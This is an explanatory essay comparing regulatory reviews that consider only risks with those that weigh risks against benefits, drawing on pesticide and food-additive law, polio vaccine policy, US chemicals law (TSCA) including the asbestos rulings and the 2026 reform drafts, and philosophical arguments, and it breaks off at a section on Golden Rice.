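# Reviewing the benefits as well as the risks of new technologies

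## What a risk-only review asks, and what a review of risks and benefits asks

The law in most countries requires a review of a new pesticide, medicine or power station before it goes into use. In a risk-only review, the legal test covers only possible harms. In a risk-benefit review, reviewers must also assess the benefits and weigh them against the harms.

US pesticide law uses both kinds of review. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and show that ordinary use will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". EPA's *Summary of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* gives a two-part definition of that phrase. For risks to people or the environment, the agency considers the pesticide's economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. For residues in food, it applies a separate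 safety standard from food law, which is close to risk-only. A weedkiller's risk to wildlife can therefore be accepted because farmers gain a lot from the product, while its residues in bread still fail the food standard.

The choice of rule affects who gets a technology and when. Under a risk-only rule, a product with large benefits and a modest harm that is hard to reduce stays off the market until its developer reduces the harm, and the people it would have helped go without in the meantime. Under a risk-benefit rule, they get it sooner, but it hurts some other people. A risk-benefit review can also be the stricter of the two. A product with a trivial risk and no real use easily passes a risk-only review, but a reviewer who has to find some benefit may reject it.

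Risk-only rules can be very strict. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its permission for Red No. 3, a dye that gives sweets and cake icing a cherry colour, because two studies had found cancer in male rats given high doses. But FDA (2025) explained that the dye causes those cancers through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the science did not support claims of a risk to people. The agency acted "as a matter of law": the Delaney Clause, a provision of US food law, bars any food or colour additive that causes cancer in humans or animals. The FDA did not have to consider the dye's benefits. Those were probably small, and manufacturers have until January 2027 (food) or January 2028 (medicines) to reformulate, so the ban does little harm. Applying the same rule to something people need would do much more.

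### Three steps, and where benefits come in

Every review has three steps, even if one official does all of them. Reviewers estimate the effects, judge whether those effects are acceptable, and decide what to do, which may mean approving with conditions.

The standard account, set out in the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment has four tasks: finding out whether a substance causes a particular harm, estimating how the harm varies with the dose, estimating how much of the substance people are exposed to, and describing the overall risk and its uncertainty. In risk management, officials combine the assessment with engineering, economic, social and political considerations to choose a course of action. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two distinct so that readers could tell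 the assessment of a risk from the reasons for a policy.

That scheme combines judging and deciding. A US appeals court separated them in 1987, in a case about toxic air pollutants. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) recounts that the court required EPA first to determine what concentration was "safe", meaning an acceptable degree of risk, without considering technological feasibility. The agency could consider feasibility only afterwards, when choosing how much extra margin of safety to add.

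A review can consider benefits at any of these points. Food regulators sometimes include them in the estimate. Oily fish, for instance, contains both useful fats and mercury, and an assessor can express the effects of both in disability-adjusted life years, which add years lost to early death and years lived in ill health. *Guidance on risk–benefit assessment of foods* (2024), from the European Food Safety Authority, covers such units and cautions that combining risks and benefits often requires value judgements, which assessors should ideally make together with the official who manages the risks and benefits. Under the pesticide statute, the agency considers benefits when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, because the statute uses the word "unreasonable".

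Sometimes benefits are first considered when the decision is made. In 1977, FDA had to propose a ban on saccharin, then the only non-nutritive sweetener on the American market, because of evidence that it caused cancer in rats. The Delaney Clause did not allow the agency to consider saccharin's benefits to diabetics or dieters. That left Congress to weigh them, and it suspended the ban and required a warning label instead.

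### Three tests and two errors

H is the harm a reviewer expects from a technology and B is the benefit, both in the same unit, such as deaths per year.

Under a risk threshold, the reviewer approves if H is no greater than some fixed limit, regardless of B. Toxicologists developed limits of this kind in the 1940s and 1950s, as the National Research Council recounts in its 1994 report. Two FDA scientists, O.G. Fitzhugh and A. Lehman, took a dose that had no observed effect on laboratory animals and divided it by 100, allowing a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and the average person and another 10 for unusually sensitive people. This method did not work for carcinogens, because even one molecule might carry some small risk. For them the limit is either zero, as in the Delaney Clause, or a number that somebody has to pick. After the 1987 ruling, EPA presumed that a lifetime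 cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person, and aimed to get as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

Under a weighing test, the reviewer approves if B − H, the net benefit, is greater than zero.

Under a benefit requirement, a technology must be shown to benefit society before anybody accepts any risk from it. Radiation protection is the usual model. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) holds that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should bring individuals or society enough benefit to outweigh the harm. Weighing risks and benefits also requires the benefit to exceed the harm, but the two tests differ when the evidence of benefit is weak. A reviewer who is weighing will use a best estimate of the benefit, whereas a strict benefit requirement counts an unproven benefit as zero, which cannot offset even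 a small dose. ICRP combines its benefit requirement with two other rules. Doses from any justified use should be as low as reasonably achievable, and planned uses other than the medical treatment of patients are subject to a ceiling on the dose that any individual may receive.

A review can err through a wrongful approval, which allows something that does net harm, or a wrongful refusal, which blocks something that would have done net good. Both definitions depend on B − H, whichever test the law prescribes, so an official can apply a risk threshold correctly and still make a wrongful refusal.

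### Fifty deaths prevented, five caused

Suppose a product prevents 50 deaths a year and causes 5, and the law permits at most 1 expected death a year. A risk-only review would reject the product because it causes more than 1 death a year. A review that weighs risks against benefits would approve it because it saves a net 45 lives a year. Under a benefit requirement, the product would be approved if the developer could prove that it prevents 50 deaths a year, or at least comfortably more than 5.

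The refusal need not be permanent. Say the developer spends three years on a redesign that brings the 5 down to 1. The new version saves a net 49 lives a year, 4 better than the old one, but the wait has cost 135 lives, and at 4 a year it takes about 34 years to earn those back. Even that assumes the developer would never have done the redesign with the old version on sale. If it would have, the wait bought nothing. (The arithmetic also treats the 5 and the 50 as interchangeable, which the 5 might dispute.)

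Suppose there is also a substitute that prevents 48 deaths a year and causes none. The product still saves a net 45 lives a year compared with having neither, but that is 3 fewer than the substitute saves, because the product prevents two more deaths and causes five more. If people would otherwise have used the substitute, approving the product is a wrongful approval. Reviewers who consider only risks would refuse the product as before, and this time they would be right, even though they never looked at the substitute.

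The baseline has changed. A baseline is the situation without the technology, against which a reviewer counts its benefits and harms. To set it, the reviewer has to forecast what people would do, not just list the alternatives that exist. If the substitute is expensive or hard to get, and would reach only a share *s* of the people who need it, it would save 48*s* lives. The product would save 45 if everybody got it, so it is better if *s* is below 45/48, or about 94 percent. Approving the product only for the people the substitute does not reach would be better still.

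Regulators disagree about how much of this is their job. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing US regulations, has agencies compare a rule with alternatives and with the world as it would look without the rule. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded a 2023 rewrite in February 2025, which put the 2003 text back in force. ICRP requires only that the net benefit be positive, and considers the search for the best available alternative beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities. On that standard the 50-against-5 product could still pass after the substitute arrives. *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (Fischhoff, 2015) treats weighing risks against benefits and comparing alternative technologies as separate kinds of analysis, and here they give opposite answers.

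The US polio programme faced a similar choice in practice. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which on rare occasions paralyses the recipient or a close contact. *Vaccine policy changes and epidemiology of poliomyelitis in the United States* (2004) reports an average of 9 confirmed cases a year from 1961 through 1989. A threshold of one case a year would have kept the vaccine off the market. An injected vaccine made from inactivated virus carries no such risk, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page *Vaccine-Associated Paralytic Polio*. But the oral vaccine gives immunity in the gut and spreads from vaccinated children to others. In a modelled group of 3.5 million, Hinman and colleagues estimated 74.1 cases of paralytic polio with the injected vaccine and 10.0 with the oral one, even though the oral vaccine itself would cause most of the 10. They warned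 that the result depended heavily on the assumed risk of exposure to wild virus, and that a major fall in that risk could alter the balance.

The benefit of the oral polio vaccine in the United States fell as wild polio disappeared from the Americas, where the last case occurred in Peru in 1991. CDC's *Poliomyelitis Prevention in the United States* describes how the agency's vaccine advisers moved the country to a mixed schedule of injected and oral vaccine in 1997, saw that vaccination rates held up despite the extra injections, and recommended the injected vaccine alone from January 2000. The oral vaccine had not become more dangerous. Its overall risk was about one case of vaccine-caused polio per 2.4 million doses, and the advisers still recommended it for countries where polio was endemic, such as Nigeria.

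### What makes a reviewer independent

Who estimates the benefits and chooses the baseline matters more when the outcome depends heavily on those judgments. An independent reviewer neither develops nor promotes the technology, and either makes the assessment itself or checks someone else's. Promoters are excluded as well as developers because a ministry whose policy depends on a technology may want it approved even if the ministry owns no shares in it.

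A review body's formal status is a poorer guide to its independence than who appoints its members, who can give them instructions, who pays them, and where they expect to work next. The European Commission drafts EU legislation and assesses the likely impacts of its own drafts, and for some years an Impact Assessment Board checked those assessments. The Commission considered the board independent. The European Parliament (2011) objected that its members were senior Commission officials, that the Deputy Secretary-General chaired it, and that it sat under the authority of the Commission's President. Parliament concluded that the members were "independent only in formal terms". Parliament competes with the Commission over legislation, so it had its own interest in the complaint, but who appoints whom is easy to check. Critics have a similar doubt about the present Regulatory Scrutiny Board because,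 as *Assessing the Quality of European Impact Assessments* notes, half its members are Commission officials who expect to return to their departments afterwards.

A body can make itself more independent by how it behaves. NanoTrust, an Austrian project on the safety of nanotechnology, got all its money in its first six years from the technology ministry, whose main interest was innovation. The project's researchers write in the OECD's *Nine Technology Assessment Case Studies* (2023) that they still tried to stay neutral by making all their information public, keeping out of political decisions and later finding other funders.

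In 1983, a National Research Council committee considered moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies altogether and advised against it. The committee found no clear advantage in any one structure, and it expected a separate organisation to respond less well to the agencies' need for timely reports. It preferred to keep the assessments in the agencies and have independent scientists review the major ones.

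### From environmental projects to technologies

In environmental impact assessment, the developer usually does the first assessment and others check it. The procedure began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which made federal agencies study the environmental consequences of their actions in advance. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's article *Should We Have Impact Assessments for Disruptive Technologies?*, every country now has some such process. The developer identifies the project's impacts and risks, considers alternatives and ways to reduce the harm, and gives the findings to the authorities and the public. The assessment is meant to inform whoever decides, including about the alternatives, and need not set a standard that the project must meet.

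Governments then extended the idea from single projects to policies, plans and programmes, and to effects on health and society. The European Commission must now assess every major legislative proposal. *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking* describes reports that set out the trade-offs between economic, social and environmental effects, and so cover benefits as well as harms. Technology assessment, a related practice, covers whole technologies, and Rogers's *Technology Assessment in the EU Institutions* (2011) defines it to include both costs and benefits.

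In an IISD article, Jiří Dusík, Alan Bond and Barry Sadler say they want developers of disruptive technologies to have a similar duty to assess impacts in advance. Most people would find it absurd if a waste incinerator appeared in a neighbourhood park with no prior assessment, and the three argue that digital technologies arrive in this way. Lawmakers have since begun to write impact assessments into AI legislation.

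The comparison is weakest at the baseline, which for the incinerator is the park. Self-driving cars, one of the article's examples, could take cars off the road if people shared them. They could also make travel easier, which could add to traffic and push the suburbs further out. To say whether the overall effect is a gain, a reviewer has to estimate how people would have travelled, and where they would have lived, without self-driving cars.

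## The case for reviewing risks alone

Forecasts like the one for self-driving cars are largely guesswork, and some people don't want reviewers to attempt them. They want reviews to cover only harms and let customers and elected governments judge a technology's value. Australia's gene technology law keeps benefits out of the regulator's assessment. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers industrial chemicals in the United States, is a better test of the idea because Congress had EPA weigh costs against benefits for 40 years and then took costs out of the finding on risk.

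### Science, markets and the claim not to be harmed

Defenders of risk-only review often argue that estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are separate jobs. Toxicologists can estimate how many cancers a solvent will cause, but how many to accept is a political question on which they have no special authority. Defenders usually cite the National Research Council's 1983 report, published when critics were accusing US agencies of bending risk estimates to fit policies they had already chosen. Leaving benefits out of the assessment makes it harder for officials to call a risk small when they really think it is large but worth taking. They have to say openly that they think it is worth taking, and other people can then disagree.

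The 1983 report does not fully support this argument, though. The committee kept economics and politics out of the risk estimate but allowed them in the decision, and a full risk-benefit review can do the same. The committee also accepted that assessors make choices the data cannot settle, such as how to extrapolate from large doses in rats to small doses in people, and that policy views can affect those choices.

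For example, a worker's exposure to a solvent depends heavily on whether the worker wears a respirator, so EPA has to make an assumption about respirator use. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes how the agency factored protective equipment into its first ten evaluations under the current law, in 2024 generally ruled out assuming its use, and in 2025 proposed to allow that assumption again. These changes followed changes of president rather than new toxicology. Labour groups objected to the 2025 proposal, arguing that EPA should consider protective equipment only when choosing restrictions, not when assessing the risk. A risk-only test does not settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as part of the risk.

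Another argument is that benefits already have plenty of advocates. A manufacturer knows what its product is good for and has reason to promote it, and buyers find out whether it is worth the price. People who may get cancer from it in thirty years have no comparable advocate, so a public reviewer who concentrates on harms fills a gap. The lobbying over TSCA largely fits this pattern. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026), the four witnesses at a House hearing on the law in January 2026 were a lawyer, a university scientist, and representatives of the American Chemistry Council and the ingredients company dsm-firmenich. In March, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Congress in *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (2026) to protect health in a way that also strengthened manufacturing, innovation and supply chains.

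This argument works much better for approvals than for refusals. Customers can decline to buy a harmless product that nobody needs, so no official has to decide whether it is useful. But they cannot buy a product that reviewers have blocked, however much they want it. Market prices also don't reflect some benefits, such as the protection a vaccine gives to people who never took it, because those people pay the manufacturer nothing.

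The moral argument is that benefits to some people do little to justify harm to others. If a company's dust scars a worker's lungs, cheaper chlorine for other people does little to justify the injury. Most people accept this about deliberate harm, and think a surgeon may not kill one patient to get organs for five others. A risk threshold extends some of that protection to harm by chance, because no benefit to others can raise the limit. TSCA provides a related safeguard by requiring EPA to consider groups that are more exposed or more susceptible than average, such as infants, pregnant women and workers, so a chemical can fail even if it poses almost no danger to the average American.

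A right against being harmed is hard to apply to risks, because nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong rights of this kind, raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If killing someone violates their rights, how small a chance of killing them does too? If any chance does, nobody may drive. Otherwise somebody has to set a limit, and it is hard to see how to do that without considering what people would lose under a lower one. The argument from rights also assumes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people believe that, but a regulator who forbids a product that would have saved lives is not merely failing to prevent deaths.

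The remaining argument, the one that persuaded Congress, is practical. Estimates of benefits and costs are easy to dispute, and companies hold much of the information needed to make them. An agency that must show a restriction is worth its cost gives its opponents many figures to attack, first inside the government and then in court. After losing once or twice, the agency may stop trying. Supporters of this view usually cite asbestos as an example.

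### Asbestos under the 1976 law

In a chemicals case, the benefits of the technology count as costs of regulating it. If EPA bans asbestos brake linings, the cost of the ban includes whatever made them better or cheaper than the substitutes, and its benefit is the cancers it prevents. So keeping "costs" out of the TSCA risk finding also means keeping out the good that the chemical does.

TSCA, which Congress passed in 1976, let tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market stay there without safety testing (Rothschild 2023, *Unreasonable Risk*). EPA could restrict one only if it posed an "unreasonable risk", a phrase Congress left undefined. Before regulating, the agency had to consider the economic consequences as well as the effects on health and the environment. It chose asbestos as the test case because hardly anyone doubted that it was dangerous.

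EPA began work on regulating asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1986 the agency concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk. In 1989 it issued a ban, in three stages, on almost all asbestos products. *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the ban, gives the agency's estimate that it would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives are discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is about $2 million to $5 million a life, which does not seem excessive.

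The court sent the rule back anyway, and EPA lost most of the ban. The law required the least burdensome restriction that would do the job, and the judges faulted EPA for comparing a total ban only with no regulation and not working out how many lives a milder rule would save. They also objected that EPA had put no number on many health benefits and then relied on them to justify the cost, which they said amounted to a "trump card". They added that the average hid large differences between products. For asbestos pipe, EPA's own estimate was three lives saved over thirteen years for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million a life. The court let EPA ban products that had already gone out of production, and EPA asked for clarification of which ones those were (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992).

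The court also objected to how EPA handled exposure estimates, a complaint that gets less attention. For some products, EPA had no direct measurements of exposure and used figures from similar products. It told the public about these "analogous exposure" estimates only after the hearings had closed, though they made up the bulk of its analysis for some bans. The judges held that this late disclosure alone deprived the rule of the evidence it needed. A risk-only review also relies on exposure estimates, so a court could have found the same fault even if the law had not required EPA to weigh costs.

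EPA never reissued the rule, and for the next 25 years it did not try to ban another chemical under that part of the law. Many agency staff, environmental groups and members of Congress concluded that a weighing test had made even asbestos impossible to ban. Rothschild, who went through EPA's archives, disagrees. She attributes the failure to the agency's refusal to quantify harms fully and put money values on them, and to its long dispute with the White House budget office over whether EPA or the workplace safety agency should deal with asbestos. She argues that EPA could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had.

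Her reading fits the ruling fairly well, but it does not rule out the weighing test as part of the problem. EPA needed a separate analysis of milder options for each product. That is a lot of work even for one substance, and tens of thousands of others were waiting, so an agency capable of meeting the standard could still end up doing so only very rarely.

The harm from losing the ban is also easy to exaggerate. Rothschild cites estimates that asbestos kills more than 40,000 people a year in the United States, but most of those deaths result from exposure decades ago, which a ban in 1989 could not have prevented. By EPA's figures, the court's decision led to at most about 200 deaths. Any greater harm would have come from the chemicals that EPA did not try to restrict afterwards, and that harm is much harder to measure.

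### The 2016 amendments

When Congress rewrote the law in 2016, Democrats made removing costs from the risk finding their top priority. To get it, they agreed that federal decisions would override more state rules on toxic chemicals. The chemical industry badly wanted this, Rothschild writes, because by the 2010s the states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical harms, and manufacturers often had to reformulate products to meet the strictest one. She thinks it was a bad bargain, because costs were not the reason the asbestos ban had failed.

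EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering "costs or other nonrisk factors". When Congress made this change, it also dropped the requirement to choose the least burdensome restriction, ordered EPA to work through existing chemicals systematically, kept new chemicals off the market until the agency had made a safety finding, and let it charge fees. In 2024, EPA issued bans on most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, and on the remaining uses of chrysotile, the type of asbestos still in use. The bans are a big change after a quarter-century of inactivity, but the duty to evaluate chemicals could have produced much of it without the bar on considering costs, and there are too few cases to separate the two effects.

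The bar has not kept EPA from losing in court. On September 15, 2026, the same appeals court sided with industry's challenge to the risk science and threw out the methylene chloride rule along with the risk finding beneath it. The judges found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary, unsupported by substantial evidence and inconsistent with the law's requirement to use the best available science (Bergeson, Engler and Schmit, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). EPA had evaluated 53 uses of the solvent in 2020 and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*).

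"Substantial evidence" is a stricter standard than courts usually apply to federal rules, and Congress has kept it in TSCA since 1976. This standard probably accounts for more of EPA's losses than the weighing test does. In 2024, another appeals court applied it to an order that only required manufacturers to test a solvent for chronic toxicity. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) reports that EPA lost that case too, because it had relied on parts of the record that were not public.

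The asbestos ban of 2024 would be an ideal comparison with the 1991 case, since the substance and the court are the same and only the legal test differs, but the court never ruled on the ban's merits. On November 19, 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban. Industry groups had argued that it went too far, and a steelworkers' union and public health groups that it did not go far enough. The judges held that none of them had standing, which requires showing an injury that the court could remedy, and so did not consider whether EPA's evidence was good enough. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under the law to outlast an appeal. Had the court ruled on the merits, the ban might have survived or met the same end as the methylene chloride rule.

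### Where the benefits went

The 2016 amendments moved the review of benefits to a later step. Once EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk. In choosing the restrictions, it has to consider the chemical's benefits, what the restrictions would cost, and whether feasible alternatives exist. It can also exempt a critical use for a limited time. The 2024 asbestos rule gives most uses about two years, but Latham & Watkins note that the Department of Energy's Savannah River Site has until 2037. The site uses asbestos gaskets to dispose of nuclear materials safely, and EPA evidently weighed the danger of the gaskets against the danger of doing without them.

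So the fights over costs have continued at the later step. An industry group told the Second Circuit, another appeals court, that EPA had not adequately considered the costs of an earlier rule on paint removers containing methylene chloride, though that rule survived. In the 2026 methylene chloride case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* accused EPA of ignoring substantial costs and failing to consider meaningful alternatives, much as the judges had in 1991. In the asbestos case, industry groups pointed out that EPA had set a workplace exposure limit for the years before the ban took effect. They argued that if the limit made the work safe enough for now, a ban went beyond what was "necessary". Congress had deleted the least-burdensome requirement, and the industry's lawyers were trying to restore much of it through the word "necessary".

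Considering benefits second still affects the outcome. Suppose an industrial chemical prevents 50 deaths a year and causes 5. Under the 1976 law, EPA could have judged the 5 deaths acceptable given the 50 prevented and left the chemical alone. Now it cannot count the 50 when deciding whether the risk is unreasonable, and it must act if it considers 5 deaths a year unacceptable. If better ventilation would solve the problem cheaply, the present law gives the better result, because a reviewer satisfied with a net 45 lives saved might never have asked for it. The laws differ most when only a ban would reduce the risk enough. EPA must then ban the chemical or grant a temporary exemption, even though 50 people a year depend on it.

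The word "unreasonable" also makes it hard to base the finding purely on risk. In ordinary English, whether a risk is reasonable depends on what one gets for it, and the pesticide statute defines the word that way. Under TSCA, EPA has to compare the risk with something else. For cancer, it has generally used a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 as its benchmark for workers, and closer to 1 in a million for the general public. Toxicology gives no reason to tolerate a risk up to a hundred times higher for workers. The gap makes sense as a judgement about what workplaces can manage, or what people accept in return for a wage, but both involve weighing costs and benefits. Inside TSCA's *Former EPA Chemicals Deputy Hopes Court Addresses TSCA Risk Standard* (2025) reports that, nine years after the amendments, a former deputy chief of EPA's chemicals office still hoped a court would say how to define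 the standard.

### The 2026 drafts in Congress

In January 2026, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) released a draft bill that would again allow costs and benefits to be considered at several points, most obviously in the section on testing. When test data or other information suggest that a chemical poses a significant risk of serious or widespread harm, EPA must now either act or publish a finding that the risk is not unreasonable, and it must make that finding without considering costs. The draft would remove the ban on considering costs, so EPA could decline to act because action would be expensive. It would also remove the ban from the rules on citizens' petitions, but keep it for EPA's main findings on both new and existing chemicals.

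The draft's change to the next step would probably matter more. EPA must now restrict a chemical until it "no longer presents" an unreasonable risk. The draft would instead have EPA "minimize, to the extent reasonably feasible," that risk. Costs now affect which restrictions EPA chooses. Under the draft, they would also affect how much risk remains, so the chemical that prevents 50 deaths and causes 5 could stay on sale indefinitely.

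For new chemicals, the draft uses benefits to decide the order in which EPA reviews them. EPA would make its best efforts to give priority to a chemical if the company reasonably believes that it would replace a more dangerous one, if it qualifies for a pollution-prevention programme such as EPA's Safer Choice label, or if the company believes it necessary for a critical US supply chain. Priority would bring a decision sooner but would not change the test. This seems a sensible way for a risk-only regime to recognise benefits, since delaying a safer substitute leads to deaths and reviewing it sooner does not require anybody to tolerate a higher risk. The supply-chain category is more awkward, because it has nothing to do with safety and could delay a safer substitute.

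The draft would also have other government departments send EPA information on critical uses, alternatives and supply-chain effects while it is still evaluating the risk, and comment on the draft evaluation before the public saw it. The assessors would still have to ignore costs, but they would be receiving letters about the chemical's importance to, say, the defence industry. People who want to separate science from politics worry about this kind of pressure.

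Other parts of the draft would weaken the review without mentioning benefits. EPA would have to ignore a hazard or exposure unless it was "more likely than not" to lead to an unreasonable risk. Latham & Watkins read this as excluding anything with less than a 50 percent chance, so EPA would have to ignore a 40 percent chance of a very serious harm. A risk-only test can still be lax, so leaving out benefits does not by itself protect people.

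The Senate's environment committee released a narrower draft on February 26 that deals mostly with the review of new chemicals. It would let EPA charge fees for another 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Like the House draft, it would give some useful chemicals special treatment. CDX's *Senate Reviews Targeted TSCA Reforms on Fees and New Chemicals* (2026) describes separate review pathways for chemicals critical to research and development. Hill Heat's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026), a critical summary, says the Senate draft also contains a "more likely than not" threshold.

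Neither draft has become law. Both committees held hearings, but by late March nobody had formally introduced either one (*Proposed TSCA Amendments*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken TSCA, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). With elections approaching, Congress put off the amendments and only extended EPA's fee authority to December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers for the Congress that begins in January. Aidala thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but is unlikely to make bigger changes to the text (*The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

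## The case for weighing benefits alongside risks

Chemical companies stand to gain if Congress lets regulators consider costs and benefits under TSCA again, but economists and philosophers with no commercial interest have also argued for weighing the two. They reason that refusing a technology also has consequences, and that a reviewer who ignores the benefits will miss most of them.

### Who a refusal harms

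The victims of a dangerous drug can usually be identified, and some hire lawyers. People who die because regulators held back a good drug die of a disease they already had, and their families rarely learn that a treatment existed. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to reject drugs too often. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug.

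The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked, not just that they were safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) by projecting forward the pre-1962 relationship between market size and the number of new drugs. The projection implied roughly 40 new drugs a year for the rest of the decade, but only about 16 a year arrived. He found little sign that the law had improved the average drug, and thought patients lost about as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

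That estimate is open to doubt, because the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in Britain, where regulators demanded less. When Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the two countries in 1978, they blamed regulation for only part of the American decline. Peltzman's paper is also weak support for having reviewers consider benefits, because the 1962 law added a test of benefit and he was criticizing what that test cost. His evidence that delay is expensive counts against any slow review, including a slow review of benefits.

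The victims of delay are sometimes visible. In October 1988, people with AIDS and their supporters protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency did get faster. Those protesters knew they were ill and which drugs were in trials, whereas someone who will get cancer in 2050 from a solvent, because reviewers blocked a safer substitute, does not know about the future illness or the blocked substitute.

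People who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can still accept much of this argument. If a product prevents 50 deaths a year and causes 5, a reviewer who counts each death caused as heavily as three deaths not prevented would compare 50 with 15 and approve it. Refusing it would be right only if each death caused counted more than ten times as much as a death not prevented. Someone who thinks no benefit can justify causing serious harm would refuse it regardless of the numbers, but would also have had to refuse the oral polio vaccine, which in rare cases causes paralysis.

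### Risks on both sides

Reducing one risk often raises another. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener collected cases of this in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) and distinguished the "target risk" that a measure is meant to reduce from the "countervailing risk" that it creates. For example, chlorine in drinking water kills the germs that cause cholera and typhoid, but it also forms by-products that may cause cancer. The new risk may differ in kind from the old one and may fall on different people.

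The judges who struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991 faulted the agency for not properly examining what would replace asbestos. Asbestos-free brake linings might stop cars less well, and the plastic pipe that would replace asbestos-cement pipe is made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer.

This is a good argument for counting every risk, but it does not show that reviewers should count every benefit. A reviewer could compare deaths from asbestos brakes with deaths from other brakes without considering their prices. Comparing risks would be nearly enough for vaccines, brakes and water treatment, because their main benefit is lowering some other risk. It would not help with a food dye or a cheaper solvent, whose benefits are pleasure and money.

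People can also apply the idea selectively. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the law professors Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected that analysts looked for the unintended harms of regulation but neglected its unintended benefits. Limits on mercury from power stations, for instance, also cut soot, which kills far more people. Manufacturers have a strong incentive to pay for research into the dangers of their competitors' substitutes, but nobody has a similar incentive to pay for research into side benefits such as the reduction in soot.

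### Precaution against doing nothing

A strong precautionary rule forbids any action that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids everything, including the steps it requires. For example, approving a vaccine and blocking it might both cause serious harm, so the rule forbids both.

The philosopher Henk van den Belt made a similar point in 2003, which Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) quote in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. Pascal thought that even a small chance of an infinite reward made it rational to live as if God existed. But Odin might exist too, and if he is jealous he will punish people who worship God. A possible disaster cannot settle what to do if the alternative could also lead to disaster.

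Few laws take the strong form, though. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, and judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires looking at its costs. The contradiction also disappears if the rule applies only to new things. The Delaney Clause, for example, may be a bad rule, but it is consistent. Its defenders still have to explain why a new product should face a test that existing products, and the harms of going without the new one, do not.

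### A bias toward the status quo

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check such explanations. They were considering whether people should use drugs or genetic changes to become more intelligent. Their test is to ask anyone who thinks raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be good. Most people say that would be bad too. They are then claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and they need to give a reason for thinking so. If they cannot, they probably just prefer what they are used to.

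There can be good reasons to oppose both raising and lowering a quantity. Evolution may already have optimized it, or the change itself may be costly or hard to undo. A dentist who opposes both more and less fluoride in tap water can cite studies of tooth decay at different doses.

Chemicals law does much worse on this test, because TSCA keeps a new chemical off the market until EPA has made a safety finding but lets the old ones stay on sale in the meantime. If an old solvent caused 20 deaths a year and its replacement would cause 4, nobody would consider switching back once the new one was in use. But a reviewer who looks only at the new solvent counts the 4 deaths it would cause and not the 20 it would prevent.

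The test works best on a quantity that can go up or down, but many technologies do not fit that pattern. People also usually know much more about the technology they already have. An estimate of 20 deaths from a solvent with fifty years of records is more reliable than an estimate of 4 from a solvent with two years of rat studies. If a mistake would be permanent, as with an organism that spreads in the wild, it may be worth waiting to learn more even when the best estimate favours going ahead. The losses from waiting therefore matter a great deal, and economists have tried to estimate them.

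### Golden Rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain that people eat. Golden Rice is genetically modified so that the grain contains it too. Scientists had a prototype in 1999 and expected commercial varieties by 2002. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

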